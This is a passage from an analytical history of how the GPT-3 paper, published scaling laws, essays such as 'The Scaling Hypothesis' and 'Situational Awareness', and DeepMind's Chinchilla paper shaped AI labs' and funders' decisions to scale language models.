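Cottier separately estimated how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. He started from the 11 months by which GPT-3 was early and lowered the figure by judgement to six months for both companies, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He lowered it because interest in large pretrained models had been growing since about 2018, which the compute trends didn't fully capture, and because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 very surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

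That engineer was Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google. She told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and that somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. She thought Google clearly had the resources to do so even before OpenAI, but she didn't know whether it would have been a priority. Her answers fit the idea that Google lacked motivation more than knowledge. A competitor's demonstration can change a company's priorities even if the company's researchers learn nothing from it.

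Irving is the only witness who described a laboratory's decision from the inside. He said that the people who worked on Gopher began enlarging their language models soon after he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. They wanted the models for research on communication and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The project therefore predated the GPT-3 paper, but the paper or the model's reputation brought it more support. Irving didn't say how much time this saved. More chips and staff could plausibly save an existing team half a year, or only a few weeks.

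The timing of other models is weaker evidence of the GPT-3 paper's influence than it seems. Cottier knew of no other model of GPT-3's scale announced before HyperCLOVA, which came a year after GPT-3. Since a year is more than enough to build one, he inferred that most such projects probably started after the GPT-3 paper. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that a rival had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020 and held it back to improve it after losing the race. His reason was that the improvements should have taken under six months, and no such model appeared in that time. But DeepMind did not publish Gopher until a year after training it, so the lack of an announcement within six months is weak evidence that no one had a model.

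Cottier guessed that rediscovery would have taken six months. He based that guess on this estimate of the speed-up at DeepMind and Google, so the agreement between the two numbers doesn't confirm either.

He could not establish how the influence had reached DeepMind and Google. They might have learned about GPT-3 privately before May 2020, since at least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with him that information sometimes leaks between laboratories. Or they might have responded to the paper, or to the excitement in July. Irving did not make clear which of these he meant by "GPT-3", and a combination is possible.

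The effect of publishing the paper depends on what rivals were responding to. If they had heard the news privately, withholding the paper would have saved little time. If the July demonstrations were decisive, OpenAI could have published the same paper with much less effect, provided it had not also sold access to the model. The whole six months counts as an effect of publishing research only if rivals responded to the paper itself. In all three cases, rivals learned that a very large model worked, and in none did they need OpenAI's training software or weights. The six months are therefore better evidence for the influence of a demonstrated result than for the influence of a published paper.

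### The paper as the risky release

OpenAI had controlled access to GPT-3 because it considered the model the dangerous part. Criminals or propagandists would have struggled to recreate the model, whereas the paper seemed to contain no truly new technique. Shevlane, whose dissertation draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, found that some researchers who worried about AI risk thought the paper was the greater danger. They thought that it and OpenAI's other 2020 publications showed many onlookers that large amounts of compute and data produce impressive capabilities, which would bring advanced AI sooner and leave the world less time to prepare.

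Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, put this most strongly. He told Shevlane that publishing the paper had by itself caused practically all of the harm from GPT-3, 99.9 per cent by his estimate. He applied Wiener's point about the atomic bomb to the scaling laws. Before GPT-3, he said, researchers had widely regarded scaling as silly, which had usefully slowed progress, and OpenAI had destroyed that protection.

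Leahy's percentage is rhetorical, and the fact that most people ignored the paper until July is evidence against taking it literally. He may still be right about the few specialists who could act on the paper. However, he had helped to found a group that wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, and such a project is easier to defend if nearly all the harm has already happened. OpenAI's critics also had two different dangers in mind. Releasing the weights would have helped people misuse GPT-3 immediately, while demonstrating that scaling worked encouraged other developers to build its successors. OpenAI could therefore have been right to restrict the model and still have underestimated the paper's influence.

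An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin said the company had considered whether results on scaling would lead governments and others to invest heavily in compute and accelerate a race. Staff weighed this risk against the benefit of making deep learning more scientific, since developers who can predict a model's loss no longer rely only on trial and error. Robin also mentioned that publishing such papers helps researchers' careers. OpenAI could monitor every request to the API but, as Shevlane observes, it could not control the ideas once they were published.

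### Traces of the scaling laws in later models

If the January 2020 scaling laws had been enough to persuade a rival, a model of GPT-3's size might have appeared elsewhere by the summer. Cottier estimated that a laboratory that had already built models the size of GPT-2 would need two months to prepare, one to train the model, and one to evaluate it and publish. He conceded that a month was too short for the last step, which took Meta four months with OPT-175B. Even with three extra months, a laboratory that read the scaling paper in January and acted at once could have announced a model in August 2020, but none did. The earliest known rival is Gopher, and the evidence from DeepMind concerns the effect of GPT-3.

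Developers clearly used the scaling laws as practical advice. Rethink Priorities describes the GPT-3-like models built before Chinchilla's revision as roughly following the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues. DeepMind's Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and, judging by its training compute, was trained on about the same amount of text. This is close to the published advice to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. But a team that had never read the scaling paper could have reached the same design by taking GPT-3's published figures and making the model bigger. Gopher's design shows that OpenAI's preference for size spread to DeepMind, but not whether it spread through the scaling paper or the GPT-3 paper.

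PanGu-α shows that making a model large was not enough. Its developers, supported by China's state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory, planned a model with 200 billion parameters but trained it on too few tokens for it to reach its potential. The advice to favour size over text also specified how much training a large model needs, so following that advice doesn't explain the shortfall. Cottier thought it about equally likely that the team ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a technical fault it couldn't fix.

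One could also search the later models' technical reports for citations of Kaplan and colleagues. The reports on PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG came out between April 2021 and January 2022, 11 to 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. A citation in any of them would prove that the researchers knew the scaling laws when they wrote the report, but not that they had read them before choosing the model's size, let alone that whoever approved the budget did so because of them. Researchers also cite well-known papers to place their work in a tradition and to satisfy reviewers, and a formula is a more respectable justification for an expensive model than a wish to match a competitor.

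A citation for a specific choice, such as the number of parameters for a given amount of compute, would be better evidence, but it would mainly show that engineers had used the paper as a recipe. A missing citation would also prove little, because a team could have learned the scaling laws through GPT-3, whose developers had helped write them. Showing that the laws changed a decision would require a budget request or planning document from between January and May 2020, after the curves were published but before GPT-3 was.

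## Public essays on scaling, and what persuaded funders

In the months after GPT-3's release, a few writers outside the large laboratories argued in public that it was only the start. The best known of their essays is "The Scaling Hypothesis", which Gwern began in May 2020 and was still extending that December. It probably comes closer than anything else from the period to showing that scaling works without showing how to do it. Gwern listed some of GPT-3's weaknesses, such as its short context window and crude way of splitting up text, which might have helped an engineer decide where to look for improvements. But he gave no training settings or code, so anyone who wanted to act on the essay had to find the methods elsewhere.

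### The argument of "The Scaling Hypothesis"

Gwern first argued that loss was still following the same trend as compute grew. He took a formula from the GPT-3 paper in which the loss is 2.57 × C^-0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of about 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute would lower it by 28 per cent, to about 1.24. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it.

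That last comparison mixes units, because he calculated the 3.3 with base-2 logarithms while the formula uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by about a quarter. If anything, the correction helps his case, because a further thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about the same proportion as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had produced a qualitative leap. He admitted that he didn't know which abilities the next such step would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

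Gwern's second point was that GPT-3 was cheap. It cost about $5 million to train at list prices, which is a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a government or a large company. He thought a model a hundred times larger might cost up to one per cent as much as the Manhattan Project. He also noted that the international fusion reactor ITER had received more than 5,000 times GPT-3's funding.

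These comparisons apply to the next step or two. In a footnote, Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error in predicting text was about twice a human's, and estimated that matching a human would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and expected the cost to fall to about $1 billion by 2038 if the price of a given result kept halving every 16 months. A funder who read the footnote would have seen that the next model was affordable but that human-level prediction was not, unless costs kept falling.

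If the trend was intact and the price was low, something else had to explain why nobody had built a rival model. Gwern thought the reason was a lack of belief. He wrote that Google Brain (Google's own AI research group) and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, but not "the courage of their convictions".

### Why Google Brain and DeepMind had not built GPT-3

Gwern thought that Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term results to spend heavily on speculative research. It did build very large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, but he thought it did so mainly in the hope of using them in products such as Google Translate.

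Gwern thought DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis", the view that the brain is a collection of modules and that researchers have to find the right algorithm for each before enlarging it. DeepMind would therefore pay to scale up a promising design, as it had with its game-playing system AlphaZero, but it would not expect general abilities to emerge from just enlarging a text predictor. He also thought DeepMind was easygoing because it believed no competitor could easily match its combination of Google's money, a large staff and proprietary code.

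OpenAI had neither DeepMind's headcount nor its long-term funding. Gwern described it as making a startup's bet that it knew "an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis is true. The scaling curves were already public, so it was a secret only in that few people believed it. OpenAI needed money to act on its belief, and Gwern gave this as the reason it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Each success would attract funding for the next increase in scale. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's methods.

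Gwern inferred what the rivals believed from what they had published and from the disdain for scaling he saw on Twitter. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no other model had come near GPT-3 in size, or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month, as part of an effort that predated GPT-3. So Gwern was at least partly wrong about DeepMind, although outsiders could not have known. A weaker version of his claim may still be true, since a company fully convinced of scaling would hardly have needed the organisational push that Geoffrey Irving credited to GPT-3.

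### A forecast and its corrections

Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course after GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Later in the essay, he asked whether GPT-3 would start such a race, with people soon calmly discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robotics data and combined with planning and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A note beside this question, dated 19 October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes."

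The note is too short to be strong evidence. The question covers both a race and a particular technical programme, and the answer doesn't distinguish between them. The note also concerns the effect of GPT-3 rather than the essay.

He was more specific in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022 for the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper. By then several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and he described DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritising scaling. He still called it "a minority paradigm" that most deep-learning researchers ignored or disliked. He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

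In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. He wrote that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into dropping their restraint. He also said the launch led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to merge Google Brain with DeepMind and have them work on a competitor.

In 2020, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. He later said the shock came two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, from a product anyone could try. He added that nobody had foreseen it, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. If he is right, a better-written essay in 2020 might have made little difference to how companies behaved.

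### The overhang argument and its critics

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made a similar case in terms an executive might use. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. He therefore considered it "entirely plausible right now" to spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

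Jones also listed possible obstacles. Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter were about a hundred times the value of GPT-3's chips, so one project at a hundred times GPT-3's scale could absorb a whole quarter's supply, and several at once could exhaust it. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips for a single training run might also be a serious problem, though Jones admitted he knew too little about distributed training to judge, and thought engineers could probably design around it. He noted that Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at less than three times GPT-3's compute, but suspected he had misunderstood this. He also worried that because trained models had no patent-like protection, competition could drive the profit towards zero if many companies built them.

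No project of that size appeared. Nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still thought the money existed, but concluded that the people who controlled it were much harder to persuade than he had supposed. Belief may have been the scarcest input in 2020, but his list of obstacles suggests that even a convinced executive might have had to wait for chips and networking.

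Readers of the post argued at the time over whether such writing was dangerous. Gwern had posted his account of Google Brain and DeepMind as a comment there, and one reader objected that it amounted to a persuasive case for other groups to compete with OpenAI. Another replied that an executive hardly needed a forum comment to ask why a competitor had something his company lacked. The first reader answered that thinking of the question was not enough to make a company act, since carmakers had known for years that electric cars were coming and had been slow to build them.

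A moderator who promoted the post to the forum's readers considered the same risk, an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and decided that it was small. This was because the moderator thought the idea was already fairly common among machine-learning researchers, and the post had already spread elsewhere. The technology news site Slashdot had carried an extract in late July.

Other informed readers saw the same evidence and were not persuaded. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021), a LessWrong writer who signs as nost divided the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

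1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss may continue to fall until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become more capable quickly enough, as the loss falls, for affordable increases in scale to matter.

Nost accepted the first three and disputed the fourth, arguing that the abilities people cared about might appear only with the last small reduction in loss, which would take many orders of magnitude more compute. The enthusiasts' main evidence against this was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost thought they were measuring that badly. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, the model had done about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model some 500 times smaller that developers had trained further on each task. GPT-3 was given only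 a few examples in its prompt, so the comparison might greatly understate its ability. Alternatively, the extra size might have added little, and prompting could not settle which was true.

This doubt was reasonable in 2021, though later models have removed much of it. It also shows how far the essays depended on the demonstration. Gwern himself wrote that the theoretical case for learning everything from text had never convinced him. The fourth step rested on what GPT-3 could do, and a funder who could try the model had better evidence than the essay.

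### Who says the essay moved them

Few people have said publicly that "The Scaling Hypothesis" changed a founder's or an investor's plans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced its author in 2024 as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". Patel knows many of those people, so his remark is some evidence, but it is second-hand, and he named no person or decision.

Gwern Branwen made no such claim for himself in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. He said he wrote his 2020 essay because he was angry at people on Twitter who took GPT-3 as proof that scaling worked badly, so its first intended audience was critics rather than funders. Speaking about shaping future AI systems, not about that essay, he said that people's influence "rounds off to 0" unless they hold one of a few key roles or work at a leading laboratory, and he recommended writing as one of the few ways around this.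 In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* he recalled that he "wrote it all down and then the rest is history", which may be a claim to influence or just a way to end an anecdote.

Some first-hand evidence exists, but it concerns individuals rather than budgets. A commenter under Jones's post reported that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June 2020, with a link to Gwern's May newsletter. Because the entry was private and written within a week of the GPT-3 paper, it is good evidence that the newsletter alarmed at least one technically informed reader. The moderator who promoted the post said that Gwern's comment had helped them build a picture of the field. Jones dropped what he was doing and turned to AI safety, but he attributed this to GPT-3 and knew of nobody else who had reacted so strongly.

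Essays could also have had a slower effect, by influencing which students entered the field and which laboratories they joined. That influence would leave few documents, so the lack of testimony is only weak evidence against it. The lack of testimony is stronger evidence against the idea that executives read the essay in 2020 and promptly changed their spending, especially since Google and its peers did not spend on the scale that Gwern and Jones had in mind.

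### What persuaded Microsoft

Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws and ten months before Gwern began his essay, so neither can have caused it. An internal email from June 2019 is unusually direct evidence of what persuaded Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, sent it to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates. It became public in 2024, partly redacted, through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

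Scott admitted he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. He became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google's capacity to train models and Microsoft's.

Scott's main example was BERT-Large, the Google model that nost later compared with GPT-3. Microsoft had Google's published design as a template, but its infrastructure was inadequate, so it still needed about six months to train the model, which has only 340 million parameters. Meanwhile, Google had moved on to larger models and was putting the results into products. Scott mentioned much better answers to questions in Google's search engine and the quality of Gmail's autocomplete.

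Scott was persuaded by a rival's products and by his own company's difficulty in copying a published model. He was already convinced that scale mattered, though he had no fitted curve for predicting the gain from the next tenfold increase. The BERT episode also complicates the distinction between publishing that scaling works and publishing how to scale. Google had disclosed much of its method, but this did not let Microsoft catch up quickly. Microsoft's failed attempt to follow the method did reveal how far behind it was.

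The email is one executive's case for a decision, and OpenAI's own presentations to Microsoft may also have mattered. But Nadella forwarded it to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal, so it is much more direct evidence of Microsoft's reasons than anything known about the essays.

A later episode is a clearer example of a private demonstration. In mid-2022 Gates, who had left Microsoft's board but still advised the company, challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, he wrote in "The Age of AI Has Begun" (2023). That September, OpenAI showed him a model passing the exam, with 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correct. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. ChatGPT had come out in between, so the investment can't be credited to the demonstration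 alone, but people close to Microsoft had seen the evidence before the public did.

### "Situational Awareness" and the second audience

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, when few large technology companies still needed persuading that language models were worth money. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling more capable future systems until the company dismissed him that spring. He addressed much of the long essay to people who direct capital and set national policy, and argued that they were still thinking too small.

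Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which combines the compute developers use with the savings from better algorithms. By his estimate, each had been adding about half an order of magnitude a year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that a second jump of that size by 2027 made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". The school ages serve the same purpose as nost's fourth step. A trend in compute doesn't show what a model will be able to do, so he had to link it to abilities by analogy.

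He then put the trend in terms an investor could use, projecting that a single training cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2028 and more than a trillion by about 2030. The 2030 cluster would need over a fifth of US electricity production. For officials in Washington, he presented the same trend as a contest with China, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development through something like the Manhattan Project.

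Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essay. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. This is the clearest case of a public text on scaling attracting money, although Aschenbrenner's judgement and connections may have attracted the backers as much as the essay did. The fund mainly bought shares in listed companies, such as chip and power suppliers. When it buys such shares on the market, the money goes to the sellers rather than to a laboratory to spend on compute.

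Evidence that the essay influenced policy is suggestive but thin. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it in September 2024. Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This clearly resembles the essay, but the Manhattan Project was already a common comparison in AI policy, and the recommendation did not bind Congress. A commissioner's statement that the essay had shaped the wording would be much better evidence than the timing.

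Aschenbrenner publicised the trend, which he treated as something the public ought to know, while urging secrecy about methods. He wanted laboratories to protect their algorithmic secrets as well as their trained models, because he thought a stolen improvement could help China as much as a cluster ten or a hundred times larger. But Chinese officials could read the essay too, and by Wiener's reasoning it gave them a motive to compete. His position is consistent if China was already convinced by 2024 that scaling works, or if doubt about scaling was no longer what held it back. That is plausible after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Publicising the trend while keeping methods secret would have been harder to defend in 2020, when fewer people believed in scaling.

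### Public texts and private evidence

The people who made the largest early investments had better evidence than any essay could give them. Microsoft could compare its search results with Google's and see how many months its engineers had spent on BERT. Gates could set his own exam. Published curves and essays are most useful to people without such access. In 2020 these were students, independent researchers and smaller investors, and in 2024 they also included legislators and their staff. Few of these readers could pay for a large model, but they could affect the pace of AI less directly by taking jobs at laboratories, buying shares in suppliers or arguing for subsidies.

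Essays can also help a decision that is already under way. An engineer who wants a larger budget has to explain the request to people who don't read technical papers, and Jones's comparison of GPT-3's cost with corporate spending would fit on a slide. This kind of influence is plausible, but nobody has produced such a slide as evidence. On the known record, the public texts of 2020 did little to move large sums, and "Situational Awareness" moved a moderate sum when much larger sums were already being committed without it.

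## The Chinchilla paper of March 2022

The essays of 2020 urged readers to scale up but left the methods to others. At the end of March 2022, researchers at DeepMind took the value of scale for granted and corrected the published advice on how to achieve it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) re-examined how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between parameters and training tokens, a question Kaplan and colleagues had answered two years earlier. Under the earlier formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. The DeepMind researchers concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with a model they named Chinchilla, which is also what the paper is usually called.

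### Three ways of finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

One method used the loss throughout training. The researchers trained each model size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had processed. They fitted power laws to these points and found that the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

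Another method fixed the compute in advance. The researchers chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that every run on a budget used the same amount of compute. For each budget, the plot of loss against model size forms a valley, because the smallest models can't make good use of the text and the largest have seen too little of it. The lowest point marks the best model size for that budget. This method gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

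Finally, the researchers fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The terms with N and D are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training, respectively. Minimising the total with 6ND fixed gives a best model size that grows as C^0.46 and a best number of tokens that grows as C^0.54.

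If parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, the best ratio between them stays the same at every scale. The researchers estimated from the training curves that this ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with 10 billion. They repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web pages and on code, and again found that the two should grow at nearly equal rates.

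### Gopher against Chinchilla

The models in these experiments were far smaller than Gopher, so the researchers tested their prediction with one large training run. For Gopher's compute, the three methods recommended between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers chose 70 billion. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the cost of each model:

Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

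Chinchilla: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

By this approximation, training Chinchilla took about 17 per cent more compute than training Gopher, although the researchers treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla did better on almost everything they measured. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly against Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4 per cent.

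Only part of this improvement came from the new split. The researchers had switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokens and the mix of text. In tests on smaller models, the changes to the optimiser and precision lowered the loss by themselves. Chinchilla had also processed more than four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test material.

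A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split between model size and training data. For 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size was about 2.9 billion parameters under the new law and about 4.7 billion under the old one. The researchers trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. There is therefore good evidence that the old law overestimated the best model size, but the estimated penalty at Gopher's scale depends heavily on one pair of models.

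### Errors in the fitted formula

The formula had mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, reconstructed about 240 of the original results from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points poorly, and its margins of error were implausibly narrow. DeepMind had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

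There were two causes. The paper rounded the exponent for data from 0.285 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, because the researchers had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this second mistake. The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

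The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the paper's other two methods. The replication's corrected formula implies about 20, which agrees with those methods and strengthens the paper's main recommendation. It also helps to explain why Gopher performed worse than Chinchilla. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training data adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla each adds about 0.08.

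The faulty formula misled some researchers. It was the only one of the paper's three results that predicted the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that relied on it, including some of Epoch AI's own. But an engineer who used 20 tokens per parameter would not have been affected.

The ratio has held up in a further check. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15 per cent from those a standard formula gives for the same designs. They refitted the law with each set of counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20. They reanalysed the old data and did not train new models.

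### A method that fits in one sentence

The Chinchilla paper mainly showed how to scale. A laboratory that had already approved a budget would have spent it differently after reading the paper, but one that doubted whether larger language models were worth building would have found little to change its mind beyond another strong set of test scores.

The Chinchilla paper's technical advice was unusually short. An engineer could remember to use about 20 tokens for every parameter, whereas most training methods involve code, a long list of settings and some practice. Hoffmann and colleagues also published Chinchilla's number of layers, learning rate, batch size and mix of training text, and noted that their methods were easy to reproduce in new settings. DeepMind did not release the model, but competitors could still apply the ratio to their own models.

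The advice also improved the business case for scaling. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs roughly a quarter of the memory and a quarter of the compute for each token it produces. An executive who thought a model like Gopher too expensive to offer to customers might have reconsidered. But the researchers also projected that a trillion-parameter model would be worth training only with 221 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens, which might have discouraged anyone who equated progress with ever larger models.

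### Two years of oversized models

If the new ratio is right, laboratories had been training models with too many parameters for the amount of training data since 2020. The table uses the model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed. The last column shows what share of each model's compute would be enough to reach the same loss, according to the corrected formula, if compute were split optimally between parameters and training tokens.

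| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | about 100% |

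Following the paper's advice would therefore have given a compute multiplier (the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result) of about 1.6 for GPT-3, two for Gopher and three for Megatron-Turing NLG. These figures are rough because the formula is based on models that DeepMind trained on its own text, none with more than about 16 billion parameters.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Pearce and Song (2024) go further in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* and blame the law's mistaken exponents for the inefficient use of vast amounts of compute.

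The law doesn't fully explain Megatron-Turing NLG, however, which took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. If Microsoft and Nvidia had started from GPT-3's figures and followed Kaplan's exponents, they would have trained about 360 billion parameters on about 390 billion tokens. Instead, they trained a much larger model on less text than GPT-3. They may have been following GPT-3's example, or they may have wanted the largest model because it would make a better announcement than the best-trained one.

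The mistake affected the 2020 paper's advice on how to scale, but not its case for scaling, because more compute reliably lowers the loss under either law. It did no harm to readers who had learned only that scaling works, but those who also adopted the recommended split got less from their compute. Publishing the method may even have slowed OpenAI's rivals, who might otherwise have followed Baidu's earlier results and collected more text.

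No one published the correction for more than two years, although any laboratory training such models could have run the experiment. DeepMind's largest fixed-budget runs each used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Gopher. Some laboratories may have found the better split and kept it private, but the delay is still evidence against assuming that competitors soon rediscover any useful method.

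Even Google, DeepMind's sister company, did not apply the ratio in time for PaLM, which it announced days after the Chinchilla paper. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and about 1.4 training tokens per parameter. It still outperformed Chinchilla, since a large enough compute budget could make up for a poor split between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged the result in the NeurIPS version of their paper, but pointed out that PaLM was nearly eight times larger and used about five times the compute.

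### Why the two laboratories disagreed

The DeepMind researchers blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Developers normally lower it gradually during training, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter training from measurements taken partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made shorter training look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its length. A version of this explanation still appears in *Agentic Large Language Models*, but two studies from 2024 found that other causes mattered more.

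Pearce and Song focused on how OpenAI's researchers had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, which are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but a substantial share of a small one's. Many of their models were very small. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes in the OpenAI study. When they counted parameters as Kaplan had, the best model size appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. They then trained five real models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

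Porian and colleagues reproduced the old result and corrected its causes one at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They started with an exponent of about 0.84 on one of their two datasets, near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the compute in the model's last layer reduced it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, reduced it to 0.60, because the original warm-up had lasted too long for small models. Matching the later decline in the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, only lowered it to 0.57. They reached 0.50 by tuning the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no decline in the learning rate.

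These were mistakes of detail that a careful reader of the 2020 paper could easily have missed. Finding them also took little compute. The largest budget at which Porian and colleagues compared models was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one twenty-thousandth of Gopher's. But they knew what answer to expect. Wiener's remark about knowing that a problem has an answer applies to methods too. Before March 2022, few people had any reason to look for an error.

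### Who used the new ratio

Meta's LLaMA paper of February 2023 is good evidence that the advice spread. Hugo Touvron and his co-authors wrote that the Chinchilla scaling laws inspired their training approach. They trained their largest model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio. They trained their smallest, with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, about seven times what that ratio recommends, because they wanted a model that would take little compute to run. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most of the tests they reported.

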